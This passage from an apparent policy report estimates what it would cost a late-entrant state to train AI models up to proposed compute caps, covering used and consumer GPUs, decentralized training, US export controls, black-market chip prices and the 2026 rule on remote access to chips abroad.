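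The A100's record is less clear. CITP put its rental price at $1.35 an hour in December 2025, and one team rented A100s for $1.25 in mid-2026. But demand has lasted. 박 reports that CoreWeave signed a new contract for A100 capacity that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's release. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that A100 servers in China, where US export rules restrict newer chips, had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000.

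Renting older chips would not have saved money. At September's rents, a run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization would have cost about $2.1 million on B200s and $2.3 million on H100s. On A100s at $1.25 an hour, it would have cost $2.8 million.

Companies also reuse older chips that are no longer the best for training. Philpot describes a cascade in which a chip trains leading models for two years, handles users' requests for the next two, and then does non-urgent work. Microsoft's cloud kept several earlier Nvidia chips in service until seven to nine years after their launch. Companies disagree about how long servers remain useful. In early 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

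Old chips could still become cheap later. Philpot estimates that the largest cloud companies spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs, which buys more than 8 million chips at about $35,000 each. Many of these will reach the resale market between 2028 and 2030. If the shortage of new chips has ended by then, used ones should lose value about as fast as CITP expected.

### Buying, training and reselling

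The cost of owning chips for one run depends mostly on how much they sell for afterward:

cost = purchase price − resale price + electricity and space + interest

A state that bought 37 used H100 servers at $165,000 each could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 100 days. It would pay $6.1 million up front, $345,000 for electricity and space, and about $117,000 in interest at 7%.

| Value lost by the servers | Cost of the run |
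|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1 million |
| 20% | $1.7 million |
| 30% | $2.3 million |
| 50% | $3.5 million |

A state that buys refurbished servers and sells them as used after 100 days could lose 30% of their value, slightly more than it would have spent on renting. Depreciation at 29% a year would account for about 9%, or half the $2.1 million baseline. The rest is the dealer's margin. Philpot finds that refurbished H100s, which a dealer has tested and may guarantee, cost 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. Buying makes more sense for several runs, because the state pays this margin only once.

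Used hardware has other costs too. Meta's failure records for Llama 3 imply that about 9% of H100s fail each year under heavy use, so a cluster of 296 would lose about seven in 100 days. Older servers may also need new memory and storage, which became much more expensive in 2026.

### What gaming cards lack

At its list price, the RTX 5090 cost less than $10 per trillion operations per second, which once made it look like a cheap source of computing power. Consumer card prices rose 35% in three months in late 2026, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), and most of that price advantage has gone. The card also lacks several features that large training runs need.

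An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. The 91-billion-parameter model that suits a 10^24 FLOP run would fill 46 RTX 5090s, leaving no room for intermediate results. To make room, a team would probably use full recomputation, which would cut useful utilization from 40% to 30%.

An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to other chips in its server. The RTX 5090 lacks this link and uses the server's ordinary expansion slots, at no more than 64 gigabytes a second. Connections between servers matter even more. With about 1,400 cards and a batch of 4 million tokens, each card handles 3,000 tokens per step, and a step takes about 20 seconds at 40% utilization. With full sharding, each eight-card server has to exchange about 546 gigabytes in that time. Over a 100-gigabit network connection, the exchange takes 44 seconds, so the cards wait and utilization falls to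 18%. A connection four times as fast could finish the exchange while the cards compute, but it makes each server more expensive.

Stray electrical faults occasionally flip a bit in memory. Data-center chips detect and correct most of these errors, but gaming cards have less protection, so a bad number can spread through the model without stopping the run. Setting aside 5% of the time for checks and repeated work would lower utilization from 40% to 38%.

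Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card driver has prohibited use in data centers, except for blockchain work. A company that respects the licence can't put a thousand of these cards in a commercial data center, though the licence doesn't slow the cards themselves. If the company had to spread them among ordinary buildings, it would have to train over slower connections. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports about 65% of data-center speed for a run of that kind, which would reduce 40% utilization to 26%.

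| What is missing | Utilization | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 30% | 1.3 |
| Fast links, with a 100-gigabit network | 18% | 2.2 |
| Full error correction | 38% | 1.05 |
| Licence for data-center use | 26% | 1.5 |

These estimates are rough, and multiplying them could count some losses twice, since a card can do its recomputation while it waits for the network. With the slow network and the allowance for errors, utilization comes to about 17%. At that rate, renting the space alone for a 10^24 run would cost about $2.4 million, more than the entire baseline run on H100s. Gaming cards are better suited to small experiments, or to adapting models that fit on a few of them.

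### How to train over slow connections

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, which is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for up to 500 steps. The sites then exchange only the total change since the last exchange:

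new shared model = old shared model − step size × average of (old shared model − each site's copy)

Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. For a model with 72 billion parameters, this cut each upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each site kept what it hadn't sent and added it to later rounds.

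These methods still require each site to hold the entire model. Other teams split the model by layers, so each site needs memory only for its own part but must constantly exchange intermediate results with other sites. Cruz's team at Macrocosmos compressed these results by a factor of 64, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. This approach suits larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic.

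### The largest runs over the internet

The FLOP figures below assume six operations per parameter per token. The last column is the share of time chips spent training instead of exchanging results, which is different from utilization.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | no figure |
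| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 82% |

Training Covenant-72B took about half the compute allowed under the lowest proposed cap. At least 70 participants, each with eight or more B200s, joined through a blockchain network that rewarded them for useful work. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Clark (2026) points out in *ImportAI 449* that Llama 2 dates from 2023.

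The 94.5% figure overstates the run's efficiency. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round, or roughly 530 trillion operations per second for each B200, which is 24% of its peak. Including communication time lowers that to 22%. The network also accepted work from only 16.9 of 24.4 active participants on average, so the accepted work used about 15% of the combined peak speed of all the chips involved. A state with several sites of its own could avoid this last loss because it wouldn't need to screen work from strangers.

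Cruz puts the rent for one Covenant participant's eight B200s at about $50 an hour. At that price, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $3.5 million at 22% utilization, or $5.0 million including the rejected work. The same run on the same chips in one data center would cost $1.9 million at 40% utilization.

Cruz argues that Orion makes a strong economic case for distributed training because it used single A100s at $1.25 an hour. The 48 chips reached 30.8% utilization while training, or about 25% including synchronization time. At 25% utilization, a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $4.4 million. Cruz expects less frequent synchronization to raise the share of time spent training to 97.8% and lower the cost to $3.7 million, which is still well above the H100 baseline. Orion also stopped after about two days to save money, so it showed that the system works but not that it can train a good model.

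Distributed training also uses compute less effectively, and a team under a cap can't make up the difference by paying for a longer run. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as using 1.5 times less compute. A run of 10^24 FLOP across eight sites would produce a model about as good as one trained with 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP in a single data center. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives an effect equivalent to using six times less compute. Better methods may reduce this penalty, and in small experiments Lidin and colleagues found that distributed training did no worse than ordinary training.

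Nothing in the method prevents someone from doubling Covenant's compute to reach 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It notes that Folding@home, a volunteer network for simulating proteins, once reached a speed that would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though its machines didn't have to train a single model together. More recent projects have attempted larger models with much less training. A May 2026 demonstration trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four sites (Victor, *Bittensor This Week*). The network that produced Covenant-72B has announced a trillion-parameter run (BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, 2026), but its next finished model, in August, had only 10 billion parameters (dendriteholdings, *Teutonic-I 10B*).

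For a late entrant, slow-link training makes the most sense at the highest caps. One site with half a megawatt of power can handle a 10^24 FLOP run, so the entrant has little reason to link sites and accept a higher bill and a weaker model. In a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, H100s and their servers draw about 37 megawatts before cooling. A state with five sites that can each power 10 megawatts of computers, but no larger site, might prefer to link them and pay up to twice as much rather than wait years for a new grid connection.

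### Sixteen H100s for five years

The smallest cluster that could reach the lowest cap in a few years is also the cheapest to buy. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. This assumes that every chip works at its full 16-bit speed the whole time:

10^24 / (16 × 989 trillion) = 63.2 million seconds, or about 731 days

At 40% utilization, the run takes 1,829 days, or five years. *Neurograf v1* reports 9.06 × 10^21 operations on four H100s in 59.2 days, which is about 45% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, sixteen chips would take four and a half years to complete the same run.

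Two used servers would cost about $330,000, and electricity and space another $345,000. About seven of the chips would probably fail over the five years, and replacing them would add roughly $125,000. The total of $800,000 is less than half the baseline price, because the owner uses each chip for much longer.

The delay makes this a poor choice. If speed per dollar grows 40% a year, a team with the same budget could wait 18 months, buy hardware that is 1.7 times as fast, and finish about six months earlier than if it had started immediately. By then it could also use better algorithms, unless a treaty had stopped research on them. The 16 chips are better suited to smaller jobs. At 40% utilization, they would take six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the most additional training the draft treaty would allow on an older model.

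## What export controls add to the cost of chips

The prices given so far apply to buyers who can order any chip they can afford. A buyer in a restricted country has to get a US licence, settle for a weaker chip, use a Chinese one or pay black-market prices. In late 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost slightly more in China than in the United States. By November 2026, Chinese sellers were asking five to six times the US price.

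### The controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has tightened its controls on AI chips and chip-making tools in stages since October 2022. The strictest terms apply to Macau and "Country Group D:5", a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement depends on the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent, so a company can't avoid it by buying through a foreign branch.

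| Item | Terms for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's B200, B300 and other leading accelerators | Licence required, and BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips | Licence required, but BIS considers each case |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Licence required |
| Tools for making advanced chips | Licence required for many types |
| Advanced chips designed in China but made abroad | The manufacturer must presume that they are restricted accelerators, and has few ways to show otherwise |

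The controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many accelerators China can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including memory that SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea with American technology. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Chinese factories have to print those patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips.

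Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse H200 sales to China too. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the exporter must certify that US customers have enough supply, have an independent company test the chips in the United States, and check who will use them. Technopolis News reports in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that the chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. In the earlier B200 example, a 25% rise in the chip's price would raise the owner's hourly cost by about 14%.

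In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China was also restricting imports. By August it was approving them case by case, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

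Nvidia's licensed sales to China then jumped to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 37 days if one company had them all. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, although US rules still allow licensed sales.

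### New licences for five countries

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 affects more of the mid-sized states that might want to train at the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted to restricted buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

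The rule also limits remote access to chips abroad and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to license chips worldwide, which BIS never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for two more groups of countries, including several Gulf states.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent don't need a licence for the five countries if the exporter reports the sale. So an American cloud company could fill a data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian university would need one for a few servers. The university might find it easier to rent from the American company.

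Export controls raise costs for buyers in these countries mainly through delay. Suppose a team leases the 370 kilowatts it needs for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s, then waits six months for a licence. The empty space costs about $477,000, which gives a multiplier of 1.2. A team that gets its licence before signing the lease avoids nearly all of this expense. BIS has had too little time to establish how fast it will decide on applications or how often it will refuse them.

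In the first weeks, supply was a more immediate problem. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries (Stan 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). BIS introduced the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and it took effect three days after the announcement. A buyer in an unlisted country therefore can't assume that its chips will still be licence-free when it is ready to order.

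Late entrants elsewhere may benefit from the controls, because when the United States shuts some buyers out, the others have less competition for the same chips. Stan reports that after the rule came out, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centers tried to rent their spare capacity to US customers.

### What a weaker chip costs

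Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the US export limits then in force. It can perform about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's peak. Epoch AI finds that it delivers 0.32 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at the 2025 price, which implies that an H20 cost about $12,000. Buyers therefore paid about 3.1 times as much for the same computing speed as they would have with an H100.

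The full cost of training on H20s is higher still. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 4.7 million H20-hours or 702,000 H100-hours. If each H20 needs the same $15,000 of server, network and storage equipment as a faster chip, the chips and equipment together cost about 4.4 times as much per unit of speed as with H100s. Electricity and space for the run cost about $1.3 million, 3.8 times as much as with H100s.

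The H20 has one advantage for training. Its memory is slightly faster than the H100's, and a task needs only about 37 operations per byte to keep its processor busy, compared with 295 on the H100. A team might therefore get more than 40% of the H20's peak speed. Fast memory helps even more when running finished models, so this kind of control raises the cost of training much more than the cost of running them.

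The gap also grows as unrestricted chips improve. The H20 offers less than a quarter of the GB300's 16-bit speed per dollar. If a control limits a buyer to one level of performance while unrestricted hardware improves by 40% a year, the premium doubles about every two years unless the seller cuts the price.

Buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which records no sales after that. This money would have bought roughly 1.5 million chips. Running together at 40% utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. The chips are spread across many companies that mostly use them for other work, but China already has enough of them for a training run of this size.

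### Chips made in China

Huawei makes China's best-known accelerators. Its Ascend 910C, which came into wide use in 2025, has a 16-bit peak of about 780 trillion operations per second and 128 gigabytes of HBM. Press reports that year put the price of a CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of these chips, at about $8.2 million. That comes to $27 per trillion operations per second, including the network. A B300 server at a US price of $550,000 comes to $31 per trillion, so the Chinese system carried no premium when measured by peak performance.

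Most of the extra cost comes from the difficulty of putting that speed to use. Huawei reported in 2025 that it reached 30% utilization while training a very large sparse model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. That is higher than the newcomers described earlier achieved with sparse models on Nvidia chips, but Huawei knows its own hardware and wrote the software for it. At the 28% utilization used earlier as an example for a team on an unfamiliar chip, the cost multiplier is 1.4.

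CloudMatrix also uses about 45% more power per unit of speed than H100 servers, which adds a few percent to the cost. Prices may have risen since 2025, because Chinese companies that couldn't get Nvidia's chips had few other suppliers. For a buyer in China, a cost multiplier between 1.3 and 2 is reasonable for domestic chips.

Quantity is a more serious limit than price. In early 2025, press reports said that only about 40% of Huawei's 910C chips were usable, while Epoch AI assumes a 60% yield for Nvidia's B200 dies. Since dies account for only about a seventh of a B200's production cost, poor yields raise the price of a chip only slightly, but they reduce the number of chips a factory can produce. Huawei also depended on foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls. It announced its own memory in September 2025, but would have to make very large volumes to replace what it can no longer import.

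Huawei's Ascend chips are good enough to train models up to at least the two lower caps. Huawei says it used 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. That training would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the limit in the "Pause Button" plan and about ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Black-market prices

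The premium for banned chips is best documented for Nvidia's B300 server. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story from the spring of 2026, gives the server's price in China and the United States. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* summarizes a Financial Times report from June.

| Date | Price in China | US price | Ratio |
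|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2.0–2.8 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | about $550,000 | 5 |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | about $600,000 | 5–6 |

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the early November price, and the US price beside it is carried over from the spring. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the last price and ratio. Reuters wrote that prices had "nearly doubled" by the spring, and the Financial Times found in June that they had more than doubled, which is consistent because prices were still rising. These are all traders' quotes, and the November ones are the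 highest asking prices, so typical deals may have been cheaper.

Reuters' sources attributed the rise to strong Chinese demand and a US crackdown that included the March prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Uncertainty over the H200 also pushed prices up. Other chips also became more expensive. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run models, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of the year, according to OODA Loop. James adds that Chinese customs had frozen imports of legally approved chips, so China caused some of the scarcity itself.

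Older chips offered better value. If an A100 server holds the usual eight chips, the June price of $82,000 works out to $33 per trillion operations per second, about half the rate for a B300 server at $1.1 million. A restricted buyer who only wants to train models and can tolerate high power use has little reason to seek out the newest chips.

In the earlier B200 example, about three-quarters of the owner's hourly cost depends on the price of the hardware, and the rest is electricity and space. A run therefore costs 1.75 times as much when the hardware is twice its normal price, and 4.7 times as much when it is six times the normal price.

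Chinese rents were much lower than one would expect from these purchase prices. Reuters found that a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 an hour for each of its eight chips. In July, a one-year contract for the similar GB300 cost $6.75 an hour per chip outside China. Owners who had bought servers before prices rose could still profit at the lower rent, but they had no reason to keep charging it once server prices had tripled.

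Resale value also affects what a server ends up costing. Someone who paid $1 million for one in the spring could have asked about three times as much in November. Someone who bought at the November price could lose money on resale, because the premium could collapse if the United States or China changed its policy. The servers also come without Nvidia's service or support. A 10^24 FLOP training run lasting 100 days needs about 129 B300s, and about three of them would break down at the failure rate Meta recorded for its H100s.

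### What can offset the premium

Cheaper electricity does little to reduce the cost of a training run. Some Chinese provinces have reportedly cut power bills by up to half for data centers that use domestic chips. At 30% utilization, a 10^24 FLOP run on Ascend 910Cs uses nearly 2,000 megawatt-hours, which costs about $150,000 at the Chinese price given earlier. Halving that bill saves $75,000, less than 4% of the run's baseline cost.

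Subsidies can reduce a firm's costs much more, but they only move them to the government. If the late entrant is the state, a subsidy doesn't make the training run cheaper.

Good engineering reduces the cost of training, and it saves more when chips are expensive. If chip time cost three times as much, the five engineers in the earlier example would save $4.2 million on a 10^24 run instead of $1.4 million. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia had made for China. Its engineers worked around the slow links and reached about 30% of the chip's 16-bit peak on a run that used three times as much compute as the lowest proposed cap would allow.

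### At which caps the premium matters

The table applies a single multiplier to each kind of buyer. For a restricted state with its own chip industry, which in practice means China, a reasonable range is 1.3 to 3, with 2 most likely. For a restricted state without one, which has to rely on diverted, old or Chinese chips, a reasonable range is 2 to 5, with 3 most likely.

| Buyer | Cost multiplier | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
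|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.0 | $2.1 million | $21 million | $211 million |
| One of the five countries, with six months of idle space | 1.2 | $2.5 million | $25 million | $253 million |
| China | 2 | $4.2 million | $42 million | $421 million |
| Restricted, without a chip industry | 3 | $6.3 million | $63 million | $632 million |
| Restricted, at the highest November price | 4.7 | $9.9 million | $99 million | $990 million |

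At 10^24 FLOP, the premium is a few million dollars, which almost any government could pay. Finding the cash to buy the servers is harder. The 129 B300s would fill 17 servers, which together cost about $9 million at the US price and $58 million at the highest November price, and the buyer can't be sure of recovering much of that money.

For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the premium is hundreds of millions of dollars. To finish in 100 days, the buyer also needs about 12,900 B300s, which fill more than 1,600 servers. An order of that size would push up the black-market price and would be hard to hide from the authorities trying to stop the trade. For a restricted state that can't make its own chips, the shortage of chips is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

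A constant price premium delays a buyer by a fixed time. If hardware improves by 40% a year, a buyer who pays twice the normal price must wait about two years to afford a training run that an unrestricted buyer can afford today, and one who pays three times the normal price must wait a little over three years. The delay is longer if the premium keeps growing, as it did in 2026.

### Whether controls still help under a cap

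BIS says its November rule will make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The reasoning is sound when training compute isn't capped, because a developer that pays three times as much for chips gets a third of the computing for the same budget, and the leaders' training runs keep growing while it saves up. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools add to the effect by limiting how many chips a restricted state can get at any price.

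Under a low cap, the leaders' training runs stop growing, and a state under export controls only has to reach a fixed target. China has already trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, so controls can no longer keep it from training at a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 and would only make each run more expensive. Controls could still hold back a smaller state, especially at a cap of 10^26, where it would need thousands of chips that few sellers can supply.

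Export controls could still help enforce a cap, because licences create records of who bought chips and where they went. Inspectors would need such records to find undeclared clusters. But the controls also give restricted buyers a reason to use the black market, which leaves no records, and 129 B300s are few enough to hide in an ordinary data center. Whether the controls help inspectors overall depends on how many chips are sold on the black market.

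Nvidia has long argued that controls help its Chinese rivals. In April, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. High prices for Nvidia's chips protect Huawei much as a tariff would, since Huawei could charge twice the US price for the same speed and still undercut a diverted B300. Reuters put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% in the spring and AMD's at 4%, which leaves about 40% to other makers, most of them Chinese. Their share will probably rise after Nvidia's withdrawal.

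Huang had an obvious interest in the argument, and a lack of HBM and the best chipmaking tools holds Huawei back more than demand does. While that lack persists, more orders raise Huawei's prices faster than its output. China also restricts imports of Nvidia's chips, so its companies would have had a protected market even if the United States had dropped every control on finished chips. The controls have probably sped up Chinese investment but slowed the resulting production. If that production catches up, China could also sell accelerators to other restricted states, which would then need neither a US licence nor the black market.

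## Renting computing power abroad

A company that can't import advanced chips may still be able to rent time on chips in another country. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally do this at any scale. A new US rule requires a licence for large rentals to them, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP can stay below its threshold.

### Renting or owning

Renting suits a late entrant that wants a single training run up to the cap. The provider has already put up the building and waited for the grid connection, and it bears the risk that the chips lose value. If the provider has chips free, the entrant can start within weeks and return them when the run ends.

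Owning becomes cheaper when the chips are busy enough. The B200 in the earlier example costs its owner about $2.27 for every hour of its five-year life, busy or idle. (The earlier figure of $2.52 spread the same cost over the 90% of hours that the owner sold.) Owning is cheaper if

share of hours in use > owner's cost per hour / rent per hour

| Rent for a B200 | Share of hours at which owning becomes cheaper | Equivalent in 30-day runs over five years |
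|---|---|---|
| $3.68 (index, April 2026) | 62% | 38 |
| $5.00 | 45% | 28 |
| $9.07 (Ornn, November 2026) | 25% | 15 |

One 30-day run uses less than 2% of the chips' life, so a team with no other use for them should rent unless it can resell them at a good price. A government that also wants to run finished models for its ministries could easily use more than 25%. But this comparison should use the average rent over five years, and the November rent is unlikely to last that long.

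### Finding chips to rent

For most of 2026, the main difficulty was finding any chips to rent. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) reported that business demand still far exceeded supply in June. In it, a manager at the reseller World Wide Technology described a typical deal as 1,000 B300s rented for a year at $5 an hour each, or about $45 million in total. At 40% utilization, that cluster would complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 13 days, so a team that wanted only one run would pay for 28 times as much computing as it needed.

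A team that has to sign a one-year contract can avoid this waste by renting fewer chips. Five servers with eight B300s each would finish the same run in under eleven months, and a year's rent at $5 an hour per chip would be about $1.8 million. Renting 429 B300s to finish in 30 days would cost nearly $19 million over the year unless the team could sublet them. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 3,500 B300s and costs $154 million at the same rent.

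Subletting became more common late in the year, because AI developers had signed long contracts to secure scarce chips and owed rent even when they had no training to do. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one well-known startup that is subletting servers even though its AI business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. A late entrant could take over a few spare months on a cluster like this without signing a long contract.

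Prices also depend on the provider. In the spring, customers offered Amazon $14 an hour for B200s. A 10^24 run would have cost $4.3 million at that price, compared with $1.1 million at the index price. Much of the gap is due to the short notice, and some is probably due to Amazon's higher margins. A smaller provider may be cheaper but is more likely to fail before the contract ends, which is a serious risk for a customer that has paid a year's rent in advance.

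### The US rule on remote access

For years, US export controls covered shipping a chip but not renting it out. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reaffirmed in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that couldn't legally import them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

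The rule of 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers chips already in a data center if the operator later starts using them for such customers. Computing that reaches a Chinese company through a third party counts too, according to iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). Online shops and social media companies may still use any amount of computing power for their recommendation systems.

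An operator can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Data centers that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In 90 days, a customer with about 3,300 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

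Law firms describe the threshold differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests that the rule adds all such customers together, while Wiley Rein refers to computing provided to "an entity". If the threshold applies to the combined total, a data center might turn away a small Chinese customer because larger ones had already used up the data center's allowance.

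Congress may go further. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is also meant to cover some foreign use of computers in the United States.

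### What a customer can train below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold than their 16-bit speed suggests, because US rules rate each chip by the number format that gives it the highest TPP. The B300 has its highest TPP, 56,000, in the 4-bit format, so the threshold equals only 214 B300s. The table shows how long a run would take at 40% utilization.

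| Chips and number format | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, 16-bit | 39 days | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 758 H100s, 8-bit | 19 days | 6 months | 5.3 years |
| 214 B300s, 16-bit | 60 days | 20 months | 16 years |
| 214 B300s, 8-bit | 30 days | 10 months | 8 years |

The rule therefore barely affects a run of 10^24 FLOP. Even a new team with 25% utilization could finish one on the H100s in about two months. A run of 10^25 would be slow but possible, while one of 10^26 would take so long that the hardware and the model would be out of date before it finished.

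Renting below the threshold could be much cheaper for a Chinese company than buying. A 10^24 run costs about $2.1 million at the baseline rent, compared with $4.2 million at the most likely multiplier for training in China. Companies in Iran or North Korea would have more trouble finding a provider, because separate US sanctions prohibit most business with those countries.

Cheaper hardware won't weaken the rule much. As chips improve, a customer will pay less for 12,000,000 TPP, but that amount won't run any faster unless the customer switches to numbers with fewer bits. If the threshold stays the same, a 16-bit training run of 10^26 FLOP started on rented chips in 2036 will still take about ten years.

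The rule's weak point is that it limits speed only at one site or a group of linked sites. Eleven separate data centers, each just below the threshold, could together perform 10^26 operations in about a year. The customer would have to train over slow connections, which raises the cost and produces a weaker model. It is also unclear whether the customer's own software would make the sites "linked". The definition includes digital links, but it describes data centers that work as a unified whole, and these eleven might have different owners who didn't know about one another.

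### Reactions to the rule

The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule as "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. This surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

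Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues.

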